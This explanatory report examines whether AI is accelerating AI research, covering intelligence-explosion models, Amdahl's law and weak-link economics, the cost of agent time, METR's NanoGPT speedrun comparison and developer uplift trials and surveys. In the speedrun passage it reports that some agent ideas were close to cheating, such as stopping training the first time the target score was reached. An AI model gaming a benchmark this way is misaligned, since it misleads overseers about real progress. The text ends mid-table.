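Most of these models add up research labour as if enough weak researchers could replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that if this were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it produces on those tasks with a given amount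 of inference compute.

Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI gets through its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that people still do hold up the research. AI that improves only in capability can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to cover all of it, so the automated workforce doesn't grow.

The condition that r exceed 1 therefore becomes two conditions. Each doubling of all the research done so far must more than double both the automated workforce and the limit that human tasks place on research. If no task can substitute for another, that limit follows Amdahl's law and doubles each time people's share of the work halves.

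This limit can keep rising even if AI never does all the research, so an explosion could begin before full automation. That makes the argument stronger than the version that starts with full automation. But the loop can now fail in two ways, and Tadepalli's estimates suggest that efficiency is the more likely point of failure. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could slow research even if both conditions held.

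### Cotra's extrapolation

Until recently the argument was about a future in which AI does nearly all the research. In November 2026, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its earlier rate, probably mostly because of AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

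A simple series shows how the time could be so short. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made about as much progress as two years would have brought at the old rate. Suppose the next two years' worth takes six months, the two years' worth after that takes three, and each later block takes half as long as the one before. The first four blocks would then take a little over 11 months and add eight years' worth of progress. The fourth would take about three weeks, so a generation time of even a month or two would have slowed the series by then.

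The result depends on the assumption that each block takes half as long as the last. If each took 20% less time than the last, the same eight years' worth of progress would take about 28 months. If progress stayed at twice its old rate, it would take four years. A single observed doubling of the pace isn't enough to show which of these to expect, especially since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

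The uplift from AI also has to keep growing just to hold progress at double speed, and has to grow faster still for progress to accelerate. Cotra thinks it's reasonable to expect better AI to provide that growing uplift. The extrapolation holds only if each gain in ability adds enough research labour to outpace the rising difficulty of research, and if that labour is still useful when chips are limited.

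Two weeks later, Davidson (2026) considered these links separately in *Updates from METR report*. He concluded that better AI adds much more research labour than he had thought. But he became only slightly more confident that extra labour could raise total research effort without a matching increase in compute, and that extra effort produces better AI. He found an explosion more likely than before, but wrote that it "could still go either way".

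Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are more confident. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. One of their methods extends the recent pace of progress without further acceleration and still gives a date before the end of 2027. A superhuman AI researcher could therefore arrive soon even if Cotra's compounding never happens, and r could still be below 1 when one arrives.

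## The view that neither will change the pace much

Many economists doubt that adding a lot of AI labour would produce a lot more research, which the cases for a large speed-up and for an explosion both assume. They accept that AI is improving quickly, and some expect it to transform the economy eventually. But they argue that research consists of many different tasks and can't go much faster than the ones AI still can't do.

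### When one step stays slow

Amdahl's law, which limited Anthropic's imagined company of 100 people, is the simplest version of this argument. Suppose agents can take over 90 days of a 100-day research project, but people need the other ten to choose what to test and to check the results. Even if the agents finish instantly, the project takes ten days, so research runs at most ten times as fast. If people need 50 of the 100 days, it runs at most twice as fast.

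Better agents add little once research is close to the limit set by the work that still needs people. If people must do ten days of a 100-day project and agents do the rest ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, a 5.3-fold gain. Agents that are a hundred times as fast raise the gain only to 9.2-fold.

Code review at Anthropic is an example of such a bottleneck. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human reviewers couldn't keep up. Suppose engineers used to spend 80% of their time writing code and 20% reviewing it. If writing becomes eight times as fast and reviewing takes as long as before, the work takes 10% + 20% = 30% of the old time, which is a 3.3-fold gain instead of an eightfold one.

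The company responded by automating part of the review. Claude now reads proposed changes before they can merge, and Anthropic estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. In the example above, halving the time people spend on review would raise the gain from 3.3-fold to fivefold. Many people who expect faster progress answer Amdahl's law by arguing that companies notice what is slowing them down and can often use AI to do part of that work too. But by Anthropic's estimate, Claude would have missed about two-thirds of those bugs, so it can't fully replace human reviewers. The time they spend still limits the gain, though at a higher level.

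New bottlenecks may also appear as old ones are removed. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Particle physics is a possible precedent, since computers hugely improved how some of its key tasks are done, but people still do a large share of the important ones. Participants in the workshop couldn't agree on a test that would settle the matter in advance. The tasks AI has automated so far may be unusually easy to specify and score. If so, we can infer little about the rest from rapid progress on them.

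### Why the scarcest task sets the pace

Economists have a more general version of Amdahl's law, in which tasks are complements, meaning each makes the others more useful but can't fully replace them. Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation appeared earlier, calls such tasks "weak links". A standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made a rubber seal brittle, and its other parts couldn't make up for that however good they were.

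The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), describes how easily one task can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even infinite output on some of them leaves the total finite. As σ approaches zero, the scarcest task alone determines the total. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what happens when tasks that make up a share s of total costs become free and nothing else changes. Output rises by a factor of

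(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Amdahl's law is the case where σ is 0.5. The exponent is then 1, so making 90% of the work free raises output tenfold. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which raises output only 2.7-fold.

But a company wouldn't leave everything else unchanged. It would move the money and people it no longer needed for the free tasks to the remaining ones. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, includes this response, which multiplies the gain by a further 1 ÷ (1 − s). The two formulas give these limits:

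| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.5, nothing moves (Amdahl's law) | σ = 0.5, budget moves | σ = 0.3, nothing moves | σ = 0.3, budget moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 | 3.6 | 72 |

Moving the budget makes an enormous difference, so the familiar limits of two and ten may be much too low. But the higher figures assume that people are equally productive at every task. An engineer who no longer writes code may be good at reviewing it but lack the judgement to choose research directions. Extra staff also can't shorten a step that takes a fixed amount of time. The real limit for a given σ probably lies between the figures in the two columns.

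Benjamin Jones uses the model to estimate how much AI could speed up research in general. About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on things other than labour. If σ is 0.5 and machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research runs 2.25 times as fast. If AI can improve only half of those tasks, because the rest depend on things like laboratories and telescopes, it runs 1.44 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to take over about half of the tasks people do now, however intelligent it was. Jones therefore thinks the share of tasks AI can do matters more than how good it is at them.

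These gains speed up research at first, but the effect fades if ideas keep getting harder to find. In the growth equation from earlier, with λ and β both at 0.5, a tenfold rise in research effort initially makes efficiency grow about 3.2 times as fast. Growth eventually returns to its old rate, and if efficiency was tripling every year, the total gain is about two years of progress. That is far from an explosion, but it would be a very large lead for one company to have over its rivals.

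As evidence of how strongly bottlenecks limit progress in practice, Jones cites a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor that covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found complementary inputs in all of them, with a typical σ of about 0.5. This is only indirect evidence about machines, because the study compared teams of different people. Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

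AI research might be an exception. Jones expects very large gains in fields where almost all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, and smaller gains in fields where experiments take up much of the effort. AI research is partly software design, but researchers also have to test their ideas on scarce chips, so it's unclear which group it belongs to.

### Slow growth in the wider economy

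GDP can grow slowly even while AI improves quickly. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. If AI made all of it free, Jones and Tonetti calculate that GDP would rise by only about 2% with σ at 0.5, and by less with σ at 0.3. Even if AI were infinitely productive in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, output would rise by less than a fifth with σ at 0.3, because the other two-thirds of the economy would limit it.

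This view has some historical support. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises Charles Jones's argument that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but growth hasn't sped up.

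An older model helps explain how so much automation could leave growth steady. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Machines eventually do almost everything, yet growth settles at a constant rate. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend a shrinking share of their income on them, and growth comes to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

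Amdahl's law gives the same pattern. If the human share of research falls by 10% every year, the limit on research speed rises at a steady rate of about 11% a year. That rate increases only if automation speeds up.

Jones and Tonetti allow for this by letting automation produce new ideas, which lead to more automation. Growth accelerates in their simulations, but slowly. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been on the old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Charles Jones similarly concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that faster growth is quite possible, but that the large gains will come only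 once AI has removed the vast majority of weak links.

The dates depend on rough measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT when machines took over each task in the past. They estimate that across American business, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. Even in their fast scenario, machines gain on people by only 9.5 points a year, whereas AI's algorithmic efficiency has been growing several-fold a year. The two measures aren't equivalent, but a forecast based on past machines could easily be too slow for AI.

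Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also objects that as other tasks become cheap, the remaining bottlenecks become more valuable to remove, so companies have strong incentives to direct their research at them. This is a good reason to expect faster automation than in the past, though it doesn't guarantee that the bottlenecks can be removed.

Neither simulation forecasts AI research itself. Algorithms could improve ten times as fast inside a few companies while GDP barely changed, because building power stations and running clinical trials would still take years. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back research in each field and slow fields hold back the economy.

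### Progress that comes from data

Another argument is that better algorithms contributed less to past progress than people usually think. Measured algorithmic progress includes gains from better data, and Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that these gains make up a large share of it. Millidge bases the claim on experience and admits to offering no detailed evidence.

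Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a more direct test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of text. They then trained models with recipes and text from different years, such as an old recipe with new text, to separate the gains from data from the gains from algorithms. Data accounted for most of the improvement. But the experiment was small and covered only pre-training, so it could have missed algorithms that help mainly in large training runs or in post-training.

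If data matters this much, automated researchers could keep improving the training code and still run short of good training data. Toner and colleagues describe a shortage of "last-mile" data, the detailed records that AI needs to learn a specific job. AI companies have plenty of data about their own research but much less about other industries, so they might automate AI research and still struggle to build systems that are useful elsewhere.

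However, improving data is also research, and agents can do much of it. One AI company employee at the workshop had used AI tools to make about a thousand practice environments, far more than one person could have made alone. Sometimes a better algorithm produces the data, as when the Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself.

Better algorithms can also reduce the need for data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues' argument that most algorithmic progress has helped models learn more from the same text, which would make a shortage less likely. Data is therefore most likely to slow automated research where it has to come from people or from real-world events that take a long time.

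### When the old inputs stop growing

Perhaps the most serious problem with expecting a speed-up is that AI's past progress required enormous growth in training compute and staff. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a shortage of power or capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, could limit the growth of compute. Agents might then only make up for the compute that companies could no longer buy.

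Charles Jones considers a similar possibility for the whole economy. In slides for a February 2026 talk, he suggests that electricity, semiconductors and the internet may have kept growth at 2%, and that AI may simply be the next invention to do so.

A slowdown in compute could also reduce algorithmic progress directly. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary from MIT FutureTech, reports that most of the past decade's gains in pre-training efficiency came from innovations that save more compute as training runs get larger. Most of the other innovations the group tested had small effects, and together they improved efficiency less than tenfold. If training runs stopped growing, companies would lose much of the extra benefit that larger runs have brought. Agents might still find new methods that work well at a fixed size, but the historical trend wouldn't be good evidence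 that they could.

Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has yet shown signs of levelling off. But the trend would also be steady if agents were replacing the growth that hiring and chips used to provide.

Suppose r is 1 and research effort has been tripling every year, but extra staff and chips now increase it only 1.7-fold. To keep efficiency tripling, agents would have to multiply effort by about another 1.7 each year, which compounds to threefold after two years and ninefold after four. Progress would be no faster than before, though without the agents it would have slowed sharply. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, agents could raise effort at most tenfold, and they would reach that limit soon after the fourth year. Progress would then slow unless AI could take over more of the remaining work.

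## What an AI researcher costs and what extra experiments return

An AI company can get more research done by hiring people, running more agents or paying for more chips to test ideas on. The best option is the one where the next thousand dollars adds the most research.

### The price of an agent's time

Anthropic's AI safety project from April 2026 is one of the few automated research projects with a published cost. The agents ran for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. METR (2026) values a researcher's time at $150 an hour, equivalent to a junior AI researcher's salary of $300,000 a year. At that rate, the two people who spent about a week on the same problem would have cost roughly $12,000.

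The agents cost about 50% more than the people, but Anthropic found that they recovered 97% of the performance lost to weak supervision, while the people recovered 23%. Each percentage point recovered cost about $190 with agents and $520 with people.

The real advantage was probably smaller. The $18,000 doesn't include the time of the people who chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, so some of the money was spent on raising the score rather than on finding a technique Anthropic could use.

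OpenAI reports that in mid-August 2026, its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day for everyday research, at the list prices outside customers pay. For October, OpenAI put the figure at $2,400. At METR's rate of $1,200 a day for a junior researcher, the daily cost of the median researcher's agents rose from about half a day's pay to two days' pay in about two months. A tenth of the research staff used over $7,000 a day in August, and Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000 a day among the top users.

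For $2,400 a day, OpenAI could pay two more junior researchers, so at list prices the agents are worth using only if they add at least as much as those two people would. A senior researcher who costs five times as much as a junior one would only have to get 40% more done to justify the same spending. OpenAI presumably runs its models for less than it charges customers, but the chips its researchers use can't serve customers at the same time, so the lost sales are also a cost.

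eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 workdays OpenAI's agents put in for every human workday in August are a measure of running time. For each eight-hour day that a person works, agents run for a total of 24.8 hours, many of them at once, and the total includes agents that other agents started. Before June, the total was less than eight hours.

The August figures imply a rough minimum price for agent time. If a tenth of the researchers each used at least $7,000 a day and another 40% used at least $600, the average was at least $940 a day, or about $38 for each of the 24.8 hours of agent time. At $38, an hour of agent time is the better buy if it produces at least a quarter as much as an hour of a person's time. We can't tell from running time alone whether it does, especially as the agents still fail at many longer tasks.

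### Demand is outgrowing supply

Spending on agents can't keep rising at this rate. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the median researcher's agents wrote 56 times as much in June 2026 as in November 2025, so their output doubled about every five weeks. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found a similar pace for use valued at list prices, and the rise from $600 to $2,400 fits it. Another year of monthly doublings would raise the median researcher's bill to almost $10 million a day.

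The supply of chips is growing much more slowly. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, written for Epoch AI, estimates that the world's capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 came largely from newer chips better suited to running agents.

OpenAI got around this limit by moving chips from other research. The share of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew a hundredfold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and OpenAI can't repeat the increase. Once there are no more chips to move, the number of agents can grow only as fast as OpenAI adds chips or makes the agents cheaper to run.

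Better chips might not make agents cheaper to buy, either. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. If so, the market price of agent time could rise even as the cost of producing it falls.

The total supply of AI agents will still be very large. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) use projected shipments of the memory that AI chips need to estimate that the compute produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. Delays in building data centres could postpone this. Even without delays, AI research will benefit from the agents only if there is enough useful work they can do.

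### Why a second agent adds less than the first

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research to picking apples with the help of a robot. The robot is cheap and fast but can reach only the low branches, while a person is slower but can reach the whole tree. Even if each has picked four apples so far, a second robot would have much less left to pick than a second person would, because the first robot took all four of its apples from the low branches.

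The model describes how many possible improvements are left after a company has spent H on humans and M on machines, here in thousands of dollars:

improvements left = k × e^(−hH − mM) + (1 − k) × e^(−hH)

The share of improvements within the agents' reach is k. People find the improvements they can reach at rate h, and agents do so at rate m. The first term counts the low apples, the improvements that both can find. The second counts the high apples, which only people can find, so M doesn't appear there.

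Suppose agents can reach a fifth of the improvements, so k is 0.2. With h at 0.01, people find about 1% of all remaining improvements for $1,000. With m at 0.2, agents find about 18% of the remaining improvements they can reach for the same amount.

| Already spent on agents | Next $1,000 on agents finds | Next $1,000 on people finds |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| $4,000 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| $8,000 | 0.7% | 0.8% |
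| $16,000 | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Agents start out as much the better buy, but they soon use up what they can reach. A company should switch to people when the next dollar finds equally much either way, which happens when spending on agents reaches

M = (1 ÷ m) × ln[k(m − h) ÷ ((1 − k)h)] = 5 × ln 4.75 ≈ 7.8

or about $7,800. By then the agents have found 15.8% of all the improvements. People would have needed about $17,200 to find as many, so the company has saved $9,400. A second $7,800 spent on agents would find only another 3.3%, whereas people would find 6.3% for the same money.

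We can compare extra compute in the same way. Suppose the company's researchers often wait for experiments to finish, and $1,000 of extra compute would let them find 1.5% of the remaining improvements. The company should then switch from buying agent time to buying compute after spending about $5,600. If the researchers are short of ideas instead, extra compute will add little, and people remain the better alternative.

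This differs sharply from Eth and Davidson's account, in which more copies of an agent simply mean more researchers. Ten times as many agents would solve the problems within their ability sooner, but they still couldn't solve the harder ones. Each new model that can solve harder problems brings another one-off gain, or level effect. If new models came out often, these gains could look like smooth, fast growth, but that growth would continue only as long as each model could solve much harder problems than the last.

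Cunningham and Shetty guess that agents in March 2026 could contribute the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work to a well-studied problem before running out of ideas. They expect the amount to vary across areas of AI research. Agents can cheaply try thousands of ways to prompt a finished model, so they may find many improvements there. Improving pre-training is harder for them because testing whether a change works at full scale is expensive.

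### A 52-fold speed-up on fresh code

The model predicts that agents will do best on code that nobody has improved before. For example, Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites, runs and times the code, then tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

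This doesn't mean Anthropic can now train its real models 52 times as fast. The test program must have been very inefficient to begin with. If the final version does the same calculations on the same chip, the original used less than 2% of the chip's capacity. The code that trains a leading model is unlikely to waste nearly that much, because engineers have spent years improving it and even a 1% saving is valuable.

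The human comparison covers a working day at most, and people can achieve much larger gains with more time. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, contributors try to train a small language model to a fixed score as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes, a 33-fold speed-up. METR estimates that this took about 1,650 hours of work, worth about $250,000.

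Early gains were cheap there too, at about $200 for each 1% improvement, when contributors were mostly using techniques that others had already invented. From about the 19th record onwards, each 1% improvement cost more than ten times as much.

### What $10,000 of agents found on NanoGPT

By April 2026, agents had received credit for four recent speedrun records, according to an earlier note from METR (2026). Cunningham and Shetty describe the agents' changes as shallow. One change replaced slow loops with faster library functions and saved about 1.2%. By contrast, human researchers invented Muon, a method for adjusting a model's internal values during training, which saved 21% and has since spread to much larger models.

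In July, METR used the speedrun to compare how much progress agents and people make for the same money. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and people make equal progress. The agent does better than people on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones.

METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records, which together cut training time by 9.8%, had taken 142 hours of work, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every record from its code. The model's estimates for those six records were lower than the contributors', so METR multiplied all of the model's estimates by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. This cost stayed surprisingly stable as training time fell from three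 minutes to one and a half, but METR doubts that it would stay stable over a wider range.

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, five days and 32 H100 chips. They started from a March 2026 record training time of 85.56 seconds. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of changes will often find one that only looks faster. METR therefore reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. GPT-5.5 had a real gain of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

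Their expenditure horizons were $2,300 and $3,300. People would gain about 1.3% for $3,300, so by definition Opus 4.8 had also gained about 1.3% when it had spent that much. It finished with about 1.5%, so the rest of its budget added about 0.2%, which people could have gained for about $500.

METR should have switched to people even before $3,300, because an agent that starts ahead stays ahead for a while after people begin to progress faster. In the apple-picking example, the company should switch at $7,800, but people working alone don't catch up with agents until each side has spent $22,000.

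Later on, the agents spent most of the money on small variations. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, largely by recombining a few settings. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the ideas from the two best models were worth accepting, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Other ideas were close to cheating, such as stopping training the first time the model reached the target score. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the agent found by measuring how long each training step took.

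Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents had all 32 chips the whole time. METR expects a better set-up to cut the cost but probably not raise the largest gain. The two human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said ideas were the bottleneck. Another $1,000 of compute would have done little for them. This may be different at a leading company, where testing an idea on a large model is far more expensive.

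The horizons depend heavily on the price of human progress:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's $2,500 figure could easily be too low. One contributor reported about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over the year, which METR didn't count. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. Including it would roughly double the cost of human progress and make the agents look considerably better. The starting code also contained some improvements by earlier agents, so the new agents had fewer easy improvements left to find.

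The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the newest models could change the result. If agents improve enough, they will eventually be the better buy at any budget, and their horizon will disappear. METR points out that if this held across all AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated.

METR's agents also worked alone, while OpenAI's researchers give their agents new problems every day. When a person has a new idea, someone still has to build it, test it and tune its settings, and agents can do much of that work. Each human discovery therefore gives agents new, easy improvements to make, which the apple-picking model leaves out. Agents working with people could remain worth their cost long after agents working alone have run out of improvements to find.

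## Do AI agents make researchers more productive, and at which parts of the work?

Measurements of how AI agents affect researchers' productivity range from a slowdown in early 2025 to a fourfold gain in 2026. AI improved a great deal in between, but the methods also differ, and the largest figures come from asking people how productive they feel or from counting lines of code.

### Trials with and without AI

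In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown result is out of date, because the trial used models of the same generation as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and agents have improved greatly since then. But the developers' mistake still matters, because they misjudged the effect of AI on their time by about 40 percentage points, and many newer estimates of uplift depend on the same kind of guess.

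METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Across more than 800 tasks, the original developers took 18% less time with AI, which made them about 1.2 times as fast, and the new developers took 4% less. Neither result rules out a small slowdown, because the intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

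METR doesn't trust these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

This can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take five hours by hand. AI makes no difference to seven of them but cuts the other three to half an hour each, so the total falls from 50 hours to 36.5, a saving of 27%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, METR will measure no saving.

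Agents also made working time hard to record, since developers often did something else while an agent ran. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) still concludes that newer models make developers materially faster, and that the true gain was probably larger than in the raw data. So AI has gone from slowing developers down to speeding them up since early 2025, but we can't tell from the second trial how large the change is.

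### What technical workers report

Surveys avoid the problem of getting people to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, how much AI increased their speed and, separately, the value of their work. A researcher might use an agent to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if the dashboard hardly matters to the project, the gain in value is small. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question.

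Value is closer to what uplift is supposed to measure, but it's harder to judge because people have to imagine what they would have achieved without AI. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was finding a slowdown among experienced developers in its first trial. They expected the figure to reach 2.5 by March 2027.

An error as large as the one in 2025 would reduce a perceived threefold speed-up to a real one of only 1.4 times. People who feel three times as fast think their work takes 33% of the time it would take by hand, but the true figure would be 40 points higher, at 73%. Nobody knows whether people still misjudge their speed this badly, but some clearly exaggerate. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions, and was confident that the two whose public work it could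 see had overstated their gains.

METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. The sample also wasn't representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and heavier users of AI reported larger gains.

METR also asked what people would pay to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. This is weak evidence, since most of the benefit goes to the employer. OpenAI's survey of its staff is more useful because it asked what their teams would give up. The median of 101 respondents would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

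If 60 people with agents are as useful as 100 without them, the uplift is 100 ÷ 60, or about 1.7, which is in the middle of METR's range for value. But the question was hypothetical, and the uplift would be smaller if respondents imagined losing their least productive colleagues first.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's staff reported a larger gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some low-value extra work. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, but finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

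In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options, and noted that people had estimated their own gains badly before. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The March poll was much larger than the surveys for the two previous models, which each had fewer than 20 respondents, but it still relied on people's guesses. METR recommends asking about value, and asking managers or people who study productivity instead of the researchers themselves.

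Counting code avoids those guesses, but Anthropic says the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer since 2024 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. There are several reasons to agree: coding is only part of the job, AI often uses more lines to do the same thing, and people now ask for code that they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand.

In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer supervising the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic probably wouldn't have given an engineer four years to make them, so counting them as four years of valuable work would overstate their value.

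Thomas Kwa of METR has worked out what the eightfold figure might imply for a researcher's whole job. Kwa's model assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with coding, and that people divide their time to get the most research done. If AI multiplies the code a researcher writes per hour by u, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and everything else, then

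uplift = (½ × u^(σ−1) + ½)^(1/(σ−1))

growth in code = u^σ × uplift^(1−σ)

When σ is 1, researchers keep spending half their time on code. Eight times as much code then means they write it eight times as fast, and the first formula reduces to the square root of 8, or an uplift of 2.8. For other values of σ, we can find the coding speed that would produce eight times as much code:

| σ | Gain in code per hour | Share of time spent coding | Uplift |
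|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well extra code substitutes for other work, because researchers adjust how they spend their time. If it is a poor substitute, they soon have enough code and spend less time coding. They would then produce eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would leave them far more time for everything else. If it is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, so a smaller gain in speed is enough to produce that much code.

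The first row, which uses the σ that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy, is hard to believe because it would require Anthropic's researchers to write code 114 times as fast and spend only 3.5% of their time on it. If Kwa's assumptions hold, coding and the rest of research are therefore less like weak links than that σ implies.

But in the model, every line of code is equally useful. In METR's first trial, developers' code was about 1.8 times as long when they could use AI, with an interval of 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.8 leaves 4.4 times as much useful code, which gives an uplift of 2.1 when σ is 1. If the code is only 1.5 times as long but half of it is nearly worthless, useful code grows 2.7-fold and the uplift is 1.6. One of Kwa's colleagues at METR raised a similar objection.

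Kwa replies that longer code can't explain most of the recent growth. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times its old level. Output then rose to eight times the old level within two quarters. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

An uplift nearer 2 is easier to defend, because it fits the surveys better and because researchers may spend more time coding than is good for their research now that agents have made it more fun. On the other hand, Kwa leaves out any help with reading, planning or analysis. Even an accurate figure for uplift wouldn't give the speed-up in AI progress, which also depends on compute.

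### Which tasks agents finish alone

How much AI agents help varies widely between tasks. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Across types of work, it ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for code that runs and serves finished models.

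A simple calculation shows what these rates might be worth. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand. Giving it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour, and if the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task. With a success rate of p, the average time in hours is

0.5 + (1 − p) × 3

| Task | Success rate | Average time | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
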